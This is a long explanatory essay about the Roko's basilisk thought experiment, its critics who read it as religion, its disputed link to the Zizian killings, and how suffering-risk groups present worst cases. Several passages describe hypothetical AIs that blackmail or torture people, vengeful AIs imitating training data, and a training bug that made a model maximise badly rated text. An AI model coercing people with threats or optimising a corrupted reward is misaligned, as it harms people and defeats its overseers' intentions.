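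Other people joke about keeping a clean record with a future AI. An explainer on the technology site Metavert, online by June 2026, ends with a note of great respect for all future superintelligent entities. Its editors declare, "We have always believed in the basilisk", and ask for an update to their file. The joke keeps Roko's idea that a future AI will judge people by what they knew and did. But the declaration echoes George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a government pretends it has always been at war with its latest enemy, so the editors are admitting that their loyalty is false.

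The same editors also seriously compare the basilisk to the pressure on companies to build AI because someone less careful will if they don't. In both cases, people help create something they fear because they expect it to come anyway. The comparison leaves out the decision theory, since competitors who already exist can put pressure on a company without predicting or simulating anyone.

Albert Burneko made a harsher comparison in *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, September 2026). He introduced the basilisk as popular among "the most exhausting humans who ever lived". He was responding to two researchers at the AI company Anthropic who had warned that AI could kill everyone. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had quit, but Burneko argued that most people in the industry who issue such warnings stay in their jobs and want the public to accept AI as inevitable. Staying is weak evidence of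 that motive, because someone may also stay in the hope of making the technology safer.

Burneko thought the "basic trick" of the basilisk was to persuade people to treat an imagined future as fixed and then obey it. He wanted them to remember that humans can decide together not to allow a technology that might kill them all. An AI that nobody builds cannot punish anyone, so this is a good answer to the version he had described, in which the wise course is to help the AI. His answer is also close to what Roko proposed in 2010.

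## Critics who read the basilisk as religion

Critics often use the basilisk to describe the people who discussed it. The blogger Chris Hallquist did so in a 2014 post titled "Roko's Basilisk illustrates the problems with the LessWrong community". Later writers extended this criticism to much of Silicon Valley and to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Critics usually accuse these people of having built a religion without admitting it. The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the religious side of the story in more depth than most of these critics and made much more modest claims.

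### Singler and implicit religion

Scholars use the term implicit religion for commitments that work in people's lives much as religion does, but that those people would not call religious. Edward Bailey, the British priest and sociologist who developed the idea, looked for strong commitments, whatever holds a group together, and intense concerns that affect the rest of a person's life. A football fan who arranges every weekend around the team and mourns with strangers after a defeat might qualify. Calling a commitment implicit religion does not imply that the beliefs behind it are mistaken.

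In *dont read this post*, Singler (2016) announced a conference paper on the basilisk and wrote that she would not debate the logic or validity of Roko's argument. She was interested in how a proudly secular community separated its own ideas from religion. In her finished article, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), she argued that Roko's argument was indebted to older religious ones, and that people who expected "the Singularity" to be a being with its own aims were showing a kind of implicit religion. This interested her because the same people treated religion as the opposite of good reasoning.

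She drew mostly on public writing online. She cites RationalWiki's copy of the post, Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 to 2014, a biographical page from his website in 2000, and Reddit threads in which people tried to defeat the basilisk. She also cites an entry on The Game, a joke contest that people lose whenever they remember it exists. The Game resembles the basilisk in that knowing about it makes you a player, but it has nothing to do with religion.

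The religious parallels are still easy to see. An enormously powerful being judges people by what they did in life, brings them back after death and torments those who failed it. Singler later told the Templeton World Charity Foundation, in *Belief in the future*, that the basilisk was "very clearly an example of implicit religiosity". Some LessWrong users had already noticed the likeness. One respondent in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* called the basilisk a "Rational Devil" to accompany the "Rational Messiah" of superintelligent AI, and found it silly and mildly off-putting.

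In The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, Singler called it interesting that an "explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". She did not claim that LessWrong users worshipped an AI, or that a religious pattern makes an idea false. In a later book chapter, she describes religion and AI as "entangled" and objects to neat categories that dismiss either one. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, took a similar approach to two long conversations in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness and the fate of the cosmos. They traced its imagery to scripture, science fiction and online communities, and noted that this did not require settling whether the chatbot was conscious.

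Singler's summary makes Roko's argument look more religious than it was. In 2016 she described the AI as "hypothetical, but inevitable", as if it were a god whose coming had been prophesied. Roko's AI was closer to an engineering proposal with a terrible flaw, and Roko wanted its designers to build something else.

Singler's second study, published in 2019, compared the fear around the basilisk with the optimism at a transhumanist conference of about 60 people at a British university. One speaker wanted technology to phase out all suffering. When Singler remarked that the group's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, members strongly denied it. She thought anxiety lay behind both the fear and the optimism. The people at the conference hoped to escape the suffering they saw around them, while frightened LessWrong readers expected something worse.

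To explain the fear, Singler adapted an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Soil, for example, counts as dirt on a dinner plate but not in a garden. Singler suggested that people become anxious about "mind out of place", meaning a mind they sense where they do not expect one. The basilisk is an extreme case because its mind does not exist yet but still seems to make demands.

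This may explain why someone would be frightened, but Singler offered little evidence of how many people were, relying on Yudkowsky's ban notice. She took members' ages and religious views from the 2016 survey (84.2% of those who answered had none), but did not report its questions about the basilisk. She wrote that people on LessWrong might respond by working to create the being that threatened them, but named nobody who had. Her example of the idea's influence on personal decisions was a Twitter user who would choose not to have children if every child born from now on would suffer at the hands of such an AI, a view that many people with no fear of the basilisk would share.

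### From a likeness to an accusation

Elizabeth Sandifer put the basilisk in the title of her 2017 book, *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. Neoreaction is a far-right movement that rejects democracy. Its best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, has proposed replacing elected government with a chief executive who has a monarch's powers. Sandifer's book begins with Yarvin, the philosopher Nick Land and Yudkowsky, according to *Let The Ants Try* (Nicoll, 2018).

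Sandifer defended this grouping in 2016, while she was raising money for the book. In *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, published by Eruditorum Press, she wrote that Yudkowsky explicitly repudiated neoreaction and that she had included him partly because she needed someone "who wasn't evil". She linked the two groups through Yarvin, who had commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong, and through the investor Peter Thiel, who had backed both Yarvin and Yudkowsky. She also wrote that the basilisk had not frightened a huge number of people, that Yudkowsky did not believe in it, and that it was "not a major tenet of rationalism".

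Six years later she told the story very differently. In Current Affairs' *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries* (2022), she said that "all of these AI cultists, broadly speaking" had a meltdown, and that Roko's argument was "entirely consistent" with the community's "cult-like premises". She was speaking in an interview, partly for laughs, but she gave no new evidence. The survey results, which appeared after her 2016 post, support her first account. Calling the argument "consistent" with the community's premises also proves little, because people can hold those premises without accepting the argument.

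In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an essay adapted from his 2024 book *Tech Agnostic*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, compares the basilisk to Way of the Future. The engineer Anthony Levandowski registered this church for the worship of an AI "Godhead". Epstein calls the church the most formal attempt to organise a belief community around fear of an all-powerful AI, and Roko's basilisk the largest and most influential.

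The available figures do not support this. When Levandowski revived his church, Way of the Future, in 2023, he claimed that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. The church had also had paperwork and money, and it gave more than $172,000 to a civil rights fund when it closed in 2021. The 2016 survey found 75 people who thought Roko's argument was correct, and Epstein names no leader, meeting or practice that connects any believers. Epstein also writes that the basilisk, like hell, brings a need to convert every nonbeliever on earth. But in Roko's version, people who had never heard of the idea were safe, so a considerate believer would not tell them about it.

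Epstein anticipates the objection that many people who imagine such scenarios are not entirely serious. He answers it by introducing Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who believes the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity are the same thing. Cannon shows that someone can sincerely combine religion and technology, but his beliefs are not evidence of what atheists on LessWrong think.

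Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of religion and law at Yale, argues that many beliefs about AI are religious by the standards of American courts. His essay, *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025), published by Canopy Forum, opens with the basilisk and then applies a test from a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation. The judge asked whether a belief system deals with ultimate questions, whether it is comprehensive, and whether it has outward signs such as ceremonies or clergy. May's evidence includes speculation that the world is a simulation, a shared set of books, and the pledge many effective altruists take to give away 10% of their income, the same share as a Christian tithe. He admits the outward signs are the hardest to show.

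May wants officials to treat these people as they treated the Quakers who advised on Cold War policy. Officials listened to them, but knew that they were pacifists. This is sensible advice about any close-knit group of experts, religious or not. May uses the basilisk to show that LessWrong users regard a computerised copy of you as you, but he could drop it without weakening his legal argument.

The science journalist Adam Becker makes a better-supported criticism in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he says rationalists want a "benevolent godhead", an AI that foresees and solves all human problems. Yudkowsky seriously proposed something close to this in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). But Roko, himself a member of the rationalist community, was attacking this hope.

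### The basilisk as shorthand

Other writers use the basilisk as shorthand for a kind of person. An essay at Lawfare, a site about law and national security, introduces it as a "notorious rationalist thought experiment" in which people are "damned to eternal torment". In World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025), a blogger writes that the basilisk is "the only thing that comes to mind" as the catastrophe Thiel means when he talks about doomsday. Thiel was giving a better answer at about that time. May reports that in lectures in San Francisco, which ended in early October 2025, Thiel described his fear of an Antichrist who might resemble the climate activist Greta Thunberg, or Yudkowsky. Thiel objects to people who want to restrain AI, which can be explained without any threat from a future machine.

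Criticism of this kind increased in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) tells the rationalist community's history under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles", and argues that this history matters now that the community's alumni want the public to trust them about AI. "The gospel according to Harry Potter" refers to the long fan fiction through which Yudkowsky spread his ideas about reasoning.

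Albert Burneko at Defector reads the basilisk as a symbol of a political attitude. He calls it an enticement to give up on human intention and "inherently regressive, fascist". He writes that it is popular among people who control a critical share of the world economy, but offers no evidence of its popularity. He also dismisses current AI as autocorrect, which badly underrates what AI could do by 2026. His case for collective choice would be just as good without either claim.

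In *Our universe is not just a computer simulation*, which The Skeptic published in October 2026, Michael Marshall criticises a related belief, which he associates with technology billionaires, that we live inside a simulation. He discusses it using Plato's cave, whose prisoners mistake shadows for the world, and Descartes's demon, which creates a perfect illusion of reality. These examples let him question the belief directly as a claim about what people can know, without readers needing to have heard of Roko.

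### What one rejected post can show

Rob Bensinger pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that anyone with a few points of karma could post on LessWrong. Nobody else had to agree with the post first. A large forum will produce strange posts whatever most of its users believe. If each of the 3,083 people who took the 2016 survey had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of writing something as odd as Roko's post, the probability that at least one of them would do it would be about 95%.

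Roko's post is evidence that some of his readers already knew about CEV, decision theory and copied minds, since he used these ideas with little explanation. But it is poor evidence that they expected punishment, because his objection to CEV worked only if they found the idea of punishment unacceptable. Bensinger called the post an "unsuccessful but imaginative stab" at working out where theories of rational choice lead.

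Carl Brown's criticism is harder to answer because it does not require anyone to believe Roko. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reproduces a passage in which Brown accepts that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk. He argues that the story still shows what powers rationalists attribute to a superintelligence, and that it leaves outsiders with an impression of an impossibly powerful AI even when they are told not to take it seriously.

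The objections from inside the community give him some support. Yudkowsky argued about what the AI would want and how well people could predict it, while it was outsiders, RationalWiki's editors, who pointed out the difficulty of reconstructing the dead from lost data. On the other hand, people tend to attack an argument where it is easiest to refute, and someone can dispute what the AI would want without accepting that such an AI will exist.

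Yudkowsky's essays and the community's replies are better evidence than Roko's post about what members believed. The table sets out the main assumptions.

| Assumption | Who held it | Limits and objections |
|---|---|---|
| People may build an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future | Yudkowsky and his institute, whose work depended on it | Thinking it possible does not make it inevitable |
| A perfect copy of you is you | Yudkowsky, who argued for it at length | Nobody has a count of how many readers agreed |
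| You should choose as if also deciding for your copies and for accurate predictions of you | Yudkowsky and researchers at his institute | Yudkowsky's theory was unfinished, and he advised people to ignore blackmail |
| You should multiply the size of an outcome by its probability and take the answer seriously | Yudkowsky, even when the answer was torture | He also wrote that, for human beings, the ends do not justify the means |
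| People today can predict the AI well enough to become targets | Some frightened readers feared this | Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth knew enough |
| The AI would carry out its threat | A small minority of survey respondents, judging by those who called the argument correct | Many commenters said it would gain nothing |
| A benevolent AI would torture its own supporters | Roko, as a reason not to build that kind of AI | Yudkowsky said he had never believed it |

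Critics are therefore right that LessWrong users seriously discussed copied minds, godlike AI and startling calculations, and that the site's founder defended surprising views about all of them. But they are wrong to treat the last three assumptions as shared beliefs too. Only those three turn a set of unusual philosophical positions into a threat, so a person can hold the first four without feeling threatened.

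The connections Sandifer describes between people are even weaker evidence. A shared funder shows what the funder was willing to pay for. Sandifer made a similar point about her own book, which also discusses the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon. She said that including Yudkowsky alongside Yarvin no more made Yudkowsky a neoreactionary than it made Yarvin a socialist.

### Religious patterns and the case for AI risk

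Resembling religion does not show that a claim is false. A doctor who tells a smoker to change their ways or suffer later follows the pattern of a sermon, but the smoker should still stop. People have to judge the warning by the evidence about tobacco.

The resemblance to religion can still be a reason for extra care. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that implicit religious stories may distort estimates of risk. It suggests that this has led the philosopher Toby Ord to overemphasize AI relative to dangers such as climate change. The paper compares AI researchers with evangelical Christians who expect the world to end soon, and with climate scientists. The second comparison is useful because climate scientists also predict disasters and can support their predictions with measurements. A critic who suspects religious bias in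 warnings about AI should be able to say which estimates are too high and what the evidence supports instead.

The usual argument for worrying about AI also requires far fewer assumptions than Roko's. In Yudkowsky's best-known summary, which Sandifer quoted in her Current Affairs interview, the AI neither loves nor hates you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Such an AI would not care who had donated and would have no reason to bring anyone back to life. It would be just as dangerous to people who had never heard of it. Someone can accept this argument while rejecting timeless decision theory and believing that a copy of them is a different person.

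The argument also does not have to be a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky objected to that comparison in a 2009 post, which MinibearRex summarised in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He argued that a large payoff does not by itself make the probability small, so the size of the payoff is not what is wrong with the wager. One of the two researchers Burneko was answering put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate may be far too high, but it is well above the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's reasoning suspicious. People would take precautions against a 10% chance of something much less serious than extinction.

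*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens its case against the wager with the "many gods" objection. Like Pascal's God, a prediction that people will lose control of a powerful AI could have rivals, such as a prediction that the same AI would prevent some other catastrophe. But researchers can compare those predictions by studying how AI systems behave, whereas Pascal's gambler has no way to test claims about gods.

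The basilisk's reputation may also have affected discussion inside the community. Another respondent to the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey complained that people had focused so much on how ridiculous the basilisk was that most of them, on LessWrong and elsewhere, never considered more plausible ideas about acausal trade.

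## The Zizians and the claim that the idea led to violence

In early 2025, police and prosecutors linked several killings to a small group that had broken with the rationalist community, and some writers partly blamed Roko's basilisk. Outsiders call the group Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as its leader. Michelle Zajko, who faces two murder charges, wrote from jail that LaSota is a close friend, not her leader, and that the group does not use the name.

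LaSota wrote that future AIs would torture her. But her scenario differs from Roko's, prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings, and none of the motives reported in the criminal cases involves a future AI.

### How the group broke away

LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the effective altruism and rationality movements. She read LessWrong and attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning. CFAR's co-founder Anna Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour, but a committee overruled Salamon. LaSota believed, for example, that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and values, so that one half may be good and the other evil. CFAR stopped inviting her after more of its staff raised concerns.

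LaSota and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women, misusing donations and ignoring animals in their plans for a friendly AI. In November 2019, LaSota and three others protested at a CFAR retreat in Sonoma County, some of them in masks and robes. An emergency call led police to believe, wrongly, that the protesters had guns, and officers arrested all four. The protesters sued the county over their treatment, but a court dismissed the case. The protest led an anonymous rationalist to publish a warning that called the group a cult and coined the name Zizians.

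Rationalists had shut LaSota out about three years before the first death. The Zizians are therefore poor evidence of what the wider rationalist community believed, though they took many of their ideas from it.

### Six deaths and the court cases

Six people died in four incidents between November 2022 and January 2025. None of the four cases had reached a verdict by November 2026.

| Incident | Who died | Charges and responses | Reported motive or trigger |
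|---|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, California, 15 November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group | Murder and attempted murder charges against Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao, with a trial due in January 2027 | A dispute with their landlord over rent |
| Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Murder charges against their daughter Michelle, who denies killing them | Unclear |
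| Vallejo, 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind, the landlord | A murder charge against Maximilian Snyder, who pleaded not guilty | Stopping Lind from testifying |
| Coventry, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member of the group | A murder charge over Maland's death against Teresa Youngblut, who pleaded not guilty | A traffic stop |

Lind had sued several members of the group for unpaid rent. He said that people on his property called him to fix a leak, stabbed him about 50 times and ran a sword through him, and that he then shot two of them. Borhanian died and Leatham survived. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors charged Leatham and Dao with Borhanian's murder on the theory that they were responsible for her death, even though Lind fired the shot. Lind was going to testify at their trial, and prosecutors allege that Snyder killed him to prevent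 that. Open Vallejo reported Snyder's plea in March 2025.

The evidence against Zajko is mostly about who killed her parents, and much less about why. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A former Delco woman tied to the Zizians extremist group* (2026), investigators say that the gun used in the killings had also fired casings found behind Zajko's Vermont home, where she practised shooting. They also found a list of mistakes on her phone, including leaving casings at the scene. Zajko had complained that her mother constantly criticised her, and unnamed sources told the newspaper that she may have expected to inherit several million dollars. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, believes that she had accomplices, but he told reporters it was difficult to say what the tipping point had been (VTDigger, 2026). Zajko had already denied the killings in a 20-page letter, in which she told the public that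 it is "being lied to" (WHYY, *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*).

Prosecutors in Vermont allege that Youngblut drew a gun and fired at least twice after Maland pulled over the car Youngblut was driving. Youngblut could face the death penalty and pleaded not guilty in September 2025 (NHPR, *Woman pleads not guilty to murder in shooting of Border Patrol agent*, 2025). The defence disputes the official account, arguing that agents wanted to detain Youngblut and Bauckholt for "alien smuggling" although they knew that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). A lawyer for Youngblut also questioned the "accuracy and forthrightness" of officers' statements (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). A September hearing was the first in more than a year, and the judge scheduled another for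 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025. Fortune (2026) lists state charges of trespassing, hindering an officer, and gun and drug offences. After several delays, the trial was due to begin in October 2026. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive. She has pleaded not guilty and will represent herself in that case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). Investigators believe that LaSota and Blank travelled to Chester Heights with Zajko on the day Zajko's parents died, but the murder charges announced in June named only Zajko.

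### LaSota's scenario and Roko's

Christopher Beam described LaSota's preoccupation with the basilisk in The New York Times on 6 July 2025, under the headline "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started". He quoted a passage from her blog saying she had eventually come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world.

This is a punishment scenario, but it reverses most of what Roko had proposed.

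| | Roko, 2010 | LaSota's blog |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the punishing | One AI, built with good intentions and working as its designers hoped | A coalition of unfriendly AIs |
| Who suffers | People who knew about the danger and gave too little | Someone who keeps trying to save the world |
| How a frightened person could try to escape | Give more | Give up |
| What the AI would gain | More help from donors, and an earlier start | Presumably, less resistance from people who want a friendly AI |

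Yudkowsky had objected to Roko that an AI might make the opposite demands. LaSota's coalition makes such demands, so a reader who knew the objection had a reason to dismiss both scenarios. Her scenario also requires the extra assumption that AIs with different goals would agree on whom to torture, even though each would prefer that the others use their resources to do it.

Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* did not reflect these differences. By March 2026, it described the group's philosophy as "heavily influenced" by the thought experiment, said that LaSota "believes the basilisk to be real", and quoted the passage from her blog as evidence. But in that passage LaSota was describing how she had come to a belief, which does not show that she still held it years later. The passage also describes a different threat from Roko's, and it cannot show what Youngblut, Snyder or anyone else in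 the group believed.

The passage is still good evidence that LaSota took the idea of torture by future AIs very seriously. She would have found it hard to arrive at that idea without the discussions of acausal blackmail that Roko's post made famous. So it is reasonable to say that the basilisk influenced her, but this does not show that it led to any of the deaths.

### What could explain the violence

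If fear of punishment had controlled the group's behaviour, its members should have tried to satisfy whichever AI they feared, by donating money in Roko's scenario or by stopping work on AI safety in LaSota's. Neither threat gives anyone a reason to attack a landlord or shoot a border agent. The fear could have had a less direct effect, since someone who expects endless torture for a cause may not be much afraid of prison. But none of the evidence reported from the cases shows a defendant thinking this way.

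The group's decision theory fits the pattern of conflict better than the basilisk does. According to Evan Ratliff, who covered the group for Wired, its members took timeless decision theory to require absolute resistance to blackmail and other wrongs. Someone who believes this may treat a demand for rent or a police order as a threat they must never give in to. Prosecutors have similarly accused members of the group of turning to violence when someone challenges their worldview.

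The researchers who developed these theories did not recommend this. Their agents refuse to pay a blackmailer, which is very different from attacking someone who asks for money. They refuse so that the blackmailer will foresee it and never make the demand. A landlord who knows nothing about his tenants' decision theory will ask for the rent anyway, so the policy cannot deter him. In *Functional Decision Theory*, a policy of refusing costs Fiona less only because her blackmailer almost never misjudges her, whereas a landlord would misjudge nearly every tenant who refuses.

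This explanation also conflicts with the first. Someone who had truly adopted a policy of never giving in to threats would ignore the basilisk, as Yudkowsky had advised in 2010. A person can be both frightened of a threat and determined to defy it, but then the defiance explains any fighting better than the fear does.

The group's moral grievance about animals is easier to connect with real people, because its members regard eating meat as a grave wrong and most people eat meat. Zajko wrote online that her mother argued with her about religion and her wish to be vegan. But many families argue about food, and none of the reported motives suggests that anyone chose a victim for eating meat.

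There is also evidence that several members were isolated. Zajko gave up a career in bioinformatics in 2021 and moved to rural Vermont, where she lived with others from the group. Bauckholt cut off friends in the autumn of 2023, and Youngblut did the same in May 2024. A CFAR employee said that LaSota looked for recruits who were already vulnerable and alone. Leatham had been a promising mathematics student, and Open Vallejo (2025) reported that her life began to unravel after her arrest at the 2019 protest. Isolation would leave members with fewer people to tell them that a plan was wrong or a belief absurd. But it may have been as much a result of joining the group as a cause of what followed, and many isolated people never hurt anyone.

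The evidence about mental health is harder to interpret. LaSota promoted a practice meant to let one half of the brain sleep at a time, but in effect it deprived people of sleep. One member died by suicide in 2018, and an anonymous rationalist blamed the practice. In March 2026, LaSota's lawyer asked for an evaluation of her competence to stand trial, saying that she could not follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to a crime ring. A judge granted the request. Concerns about a defendant's competence also delayed the trial over the 2022 attack in Vallejo. These evaluations test whether defendants can currently understand a trial and help their lawyers, so they cannot show what anyone's state of mind was several years earlier or whether an idea caused an illness.

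Salamon pointed to the wider culture, telling Beam that people concerned about AI have an all-or-nothing outlook, in which AI will either solve every problem or kill everyone, and that this is already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. If everything depends on a few people doing the right thing, opponents can seem monstrous and ordinary rules trivial. She knew LaSota and the community well, but she was also one of the group's adversaries.

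Her account doesn't depend on the basilisk. An AI that kills everyone, regardless of who helped to build it, is enough to create such high stakes, and far more people believe in that possibility than ever believed Roko's argument. But because so many people share this outlook without becoming violent, her account cannot explain why this group did. It works best when combined with the evidence of isolation, because people who think everything is at stake are more dangerous when they hear only from each other.

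### Why one group cannot settle the question

Five people face murder charges in these cases, but they belonged to the same small circle, so they cannot count as five independent examples. They also had nearly everything else in common, including their isolation, feuds and beliefs about animals. The obvious way to test whether punishment scenarios make people violent would be to compare this circle with a group that shared those traits but had never heard of the basilisk, and no such group is available.

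The group's writings contain many unusual beliefs that could be blamed for the violence, so a better test is to ask how many people who know the idea become violent. About 1,500 respondents to the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers knew the thought experiment, and Slate, HBO and xkcd brought it to a far larger audience. The readers who were frightened enough to contact RationalWiki or LessWrong's moderators wanted reassurance. If the idea led to violence at all often, there should be many more cases by now.

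These numbers cannot rule out a rare effect. If the idea contributed to violence in one person out of 100,000, and only in people already desperate, a survey of a few thousand would almost certainly miss it. Letters, messages or testimony in which a defendant gives fear of a future AI as a reason for an attack would be much better evidence, and the trials may produce some.

### From a joke to a possible danger

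In 2018, The Conversation presented the basilisk as the "spark" that brought Musk and Grimes together, but by 2025 it was appearing in coverage of a murder investigation. Longreads (2025), recommending Ratliff's article, listed the basilisk with timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism" among the ideas that made the story an "explanatory minefield". Ratliff wrote that the group's story had begun to seem like "some kind of basilisk", because people who examined it became trapped in its world. Journalists had joked for years that learning about the argument put readers in danger, but Ratliff was applying the comparison to a story about real deaths.

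Earlier articles described an imaginary AI that threatened the reader, but after 2025 readers could worry about what believers might do to other people. Critics who had called members of the rationalist community gullible now had a more serious charge against the community, even though it had excluded LaSota long before.

Long profiles and reference pages contributed more to this change than court reporting did. VTDigger and The Philadelphia Inquirer described the group's beliefs in their accounts of Zajko's murder charges but did not mention the basilisk. VTDigger mentioned only veganism and preventing harm from AI. By contrast, Wikipedia's article on Roko's basilisk discussed the Zizians in March 2026. Jokes about the basilisk also continued, so it is now known both as a joke and for its association with the Zizians.

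In February 2025, Snyder dictated a long statement to reporters over a jail phone, addressed to Yudkowsky, whom Snyder said he had once followed. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." In 2019, before these cases, guidelines for people who write about extreme suffering had addressed the worry that ideas about it might encourage violence.

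## How suffering-risk organisations present worst cases

Those guidelines came from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a nonprofit whose research group, the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), studied suffering risks, or s-risks. EAF's staff wanted people to take terrible futures seriously, and a story about torture easily gets attention. But such stories can also frighten people or make the subject look ridiculous, and the staff feared that some readers might conclude humanity would be better off extinct.

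Newcomers can learn about s-risks from several introductions. The Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* is the text of a talk Max Daniel gave to effective altruists in Boston in 2017. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers the subject at greater length. Liu and Writer (2024) wrote the script for an animated video by Rational Animations. The Center for Reducing Suffering's short essay *Non-Negligible* is about whether s-risks are likely enough to matter.

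| Introduction | Main examples | Does an AI punish anyone? | Probability | Main objection answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational Research Institute (Daniel's talk) | A man torments a digital copy of a woman to make her work | No, a human does the coercing | Not much lower than that of extinction caused by AI | S-risks would require evil intent |
| DiGiovanni | Factory farming, forced digital labour, conflicts between AIs | Possibly, since vengeful AIs are one of many causes | Much lower than that of extinction, for the worst s-risks | Nobody can predict the far future well enough to help |
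| Liu and Writer | Galactic dictators, factory farms on countless planets, a suffering program copied onto billions of computers | No | Possibly significant, and worth attention even if small | The scenarios sound like science fiction |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | Factory farming on a cosmic scale, oppressive regimes, digital minds that cannot speak for themselves | No | Too high to neglect, because there are many routes to disaster | Worrying about s-risks is like accepting Pascal's wager |

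### Examples that do not threaten the audience

In his talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel began with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to persuade digital copies of people to run their owners' smart homes. When a copy called Greta refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she spends many months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel then told the audience that this scenario was "virtually certain" never to happen, because any specific future people imagine now is unlikely to happen exactly as imagined.

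Matt's treatment of Greta resembles Roko's scenario, since he torments a copied mind to change someone's behaviour. But he wants Greta to do something she can still do, so the main puzzle about the basilisk, why an AI would torture people over choices they have already made, doesn't arise. Daniel's audience also had no reason to feel threatened, because hearing about Greta could not put anyone in her position.

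Daniel used the story to illustrate that minds running on computers might be able to suffer, and that people can cause severe suffering without wanting it for its own sake. Matt, for example, only wants an obedient butler. Daniel added that the story was not an s-risk, because he defined s-risks as involving far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

Tobias Baumann, a researcher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, has used the example of an AI that simulates people to study human psychology or predict what humans would do in a conflict. If the simulated people can feel, they may suffer as much as the copies in Roko's scenario. But their suffering is a side effect of the AI's research, and the AI does not use it to threaten anyone.

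DiGiovanni comes closest to describing a punishment scenario. The section on s-risks that somebody causes deliberately includes dictators who inflict extreme punishments on people who break their rules. AIs could also become vengeful, either because their training happens to favour that trait or because they imitate vengeful people in their training data. DiGiovanni cites the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as an example of such imitation. Two AIs in conflict might also cause suffering as a tactic, though neither wants it for its own sake.

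DiGiovanni discusses the general subject that LessWrong once banned, but none of these AIs punishes people for failing to help create it. DiGiovanni mostly treats threats as a problem for AI designers to solve. One proposal, called surrogate goals, is to change what an AI cares about so that threats against it do less damage. DiGiovanni also recommends research on how agents that make decisions in similar ways might cooperate, which is a helpful use of the reasoning that Roko used.

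The guide also describes a more ordinary way for an AI with good aims to produce a terrible result, which DiGiovanni calls a near miss. An AI that is indifferent to suffering usually has no reason to increase it. But if designers make a mistake when training an AI to care about suffering, it might try to increase suffering instead of reducing it. In a low-stakes example from 2019, OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it learn to produce as much of that text as possible. Roko also feared that a supposedly benevolent design could go horribly wrong, but a near miss doesn't require blackmail or predictions by people in the past.

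Liu and Writer leave out AIs that punish people. They adapt their scenarios from Baumann's work and cover each in a sentence or less, without describing what any one victim would go through. They admit that the scenarios can sound like science fiction, but point out that H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, long before anyone built one. The example shows that a strange idea can come true, but novelists have also imagined many weapons that nobody ever built.

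None of these writers tells the audience that learning about s-risks is dangerous, a warning that journalists often gave about the basilisk.

### Probability and Pascal's wager

Daniel warned his audience not to judge a risk only by how bad it would be. He considered it a mistake to argue that people should prevent s-risks simply because people should prevent the worst risks and s-risks are the worst. That argument leaves out how likely s-risks are, how much anyone can do about them, and how many people are already trying. Daniel said it would make no sense to work on s-risks if their probability were zero.

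Daniel wanted people to remember one thing about the probability of s-risks: "This is not Pascal's wager!" He argued that Pascal had relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books and had no good reason to think one kind of hell more likely than another. S-risks, by contrast, could result from technologies people already had other reasons to expect, such as superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can feel. He concluded that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. This is a good reply to the charge that the worry is arbitrary, but he gave no figure, so the comparison is useful only to people who already have an estimate for extinction.

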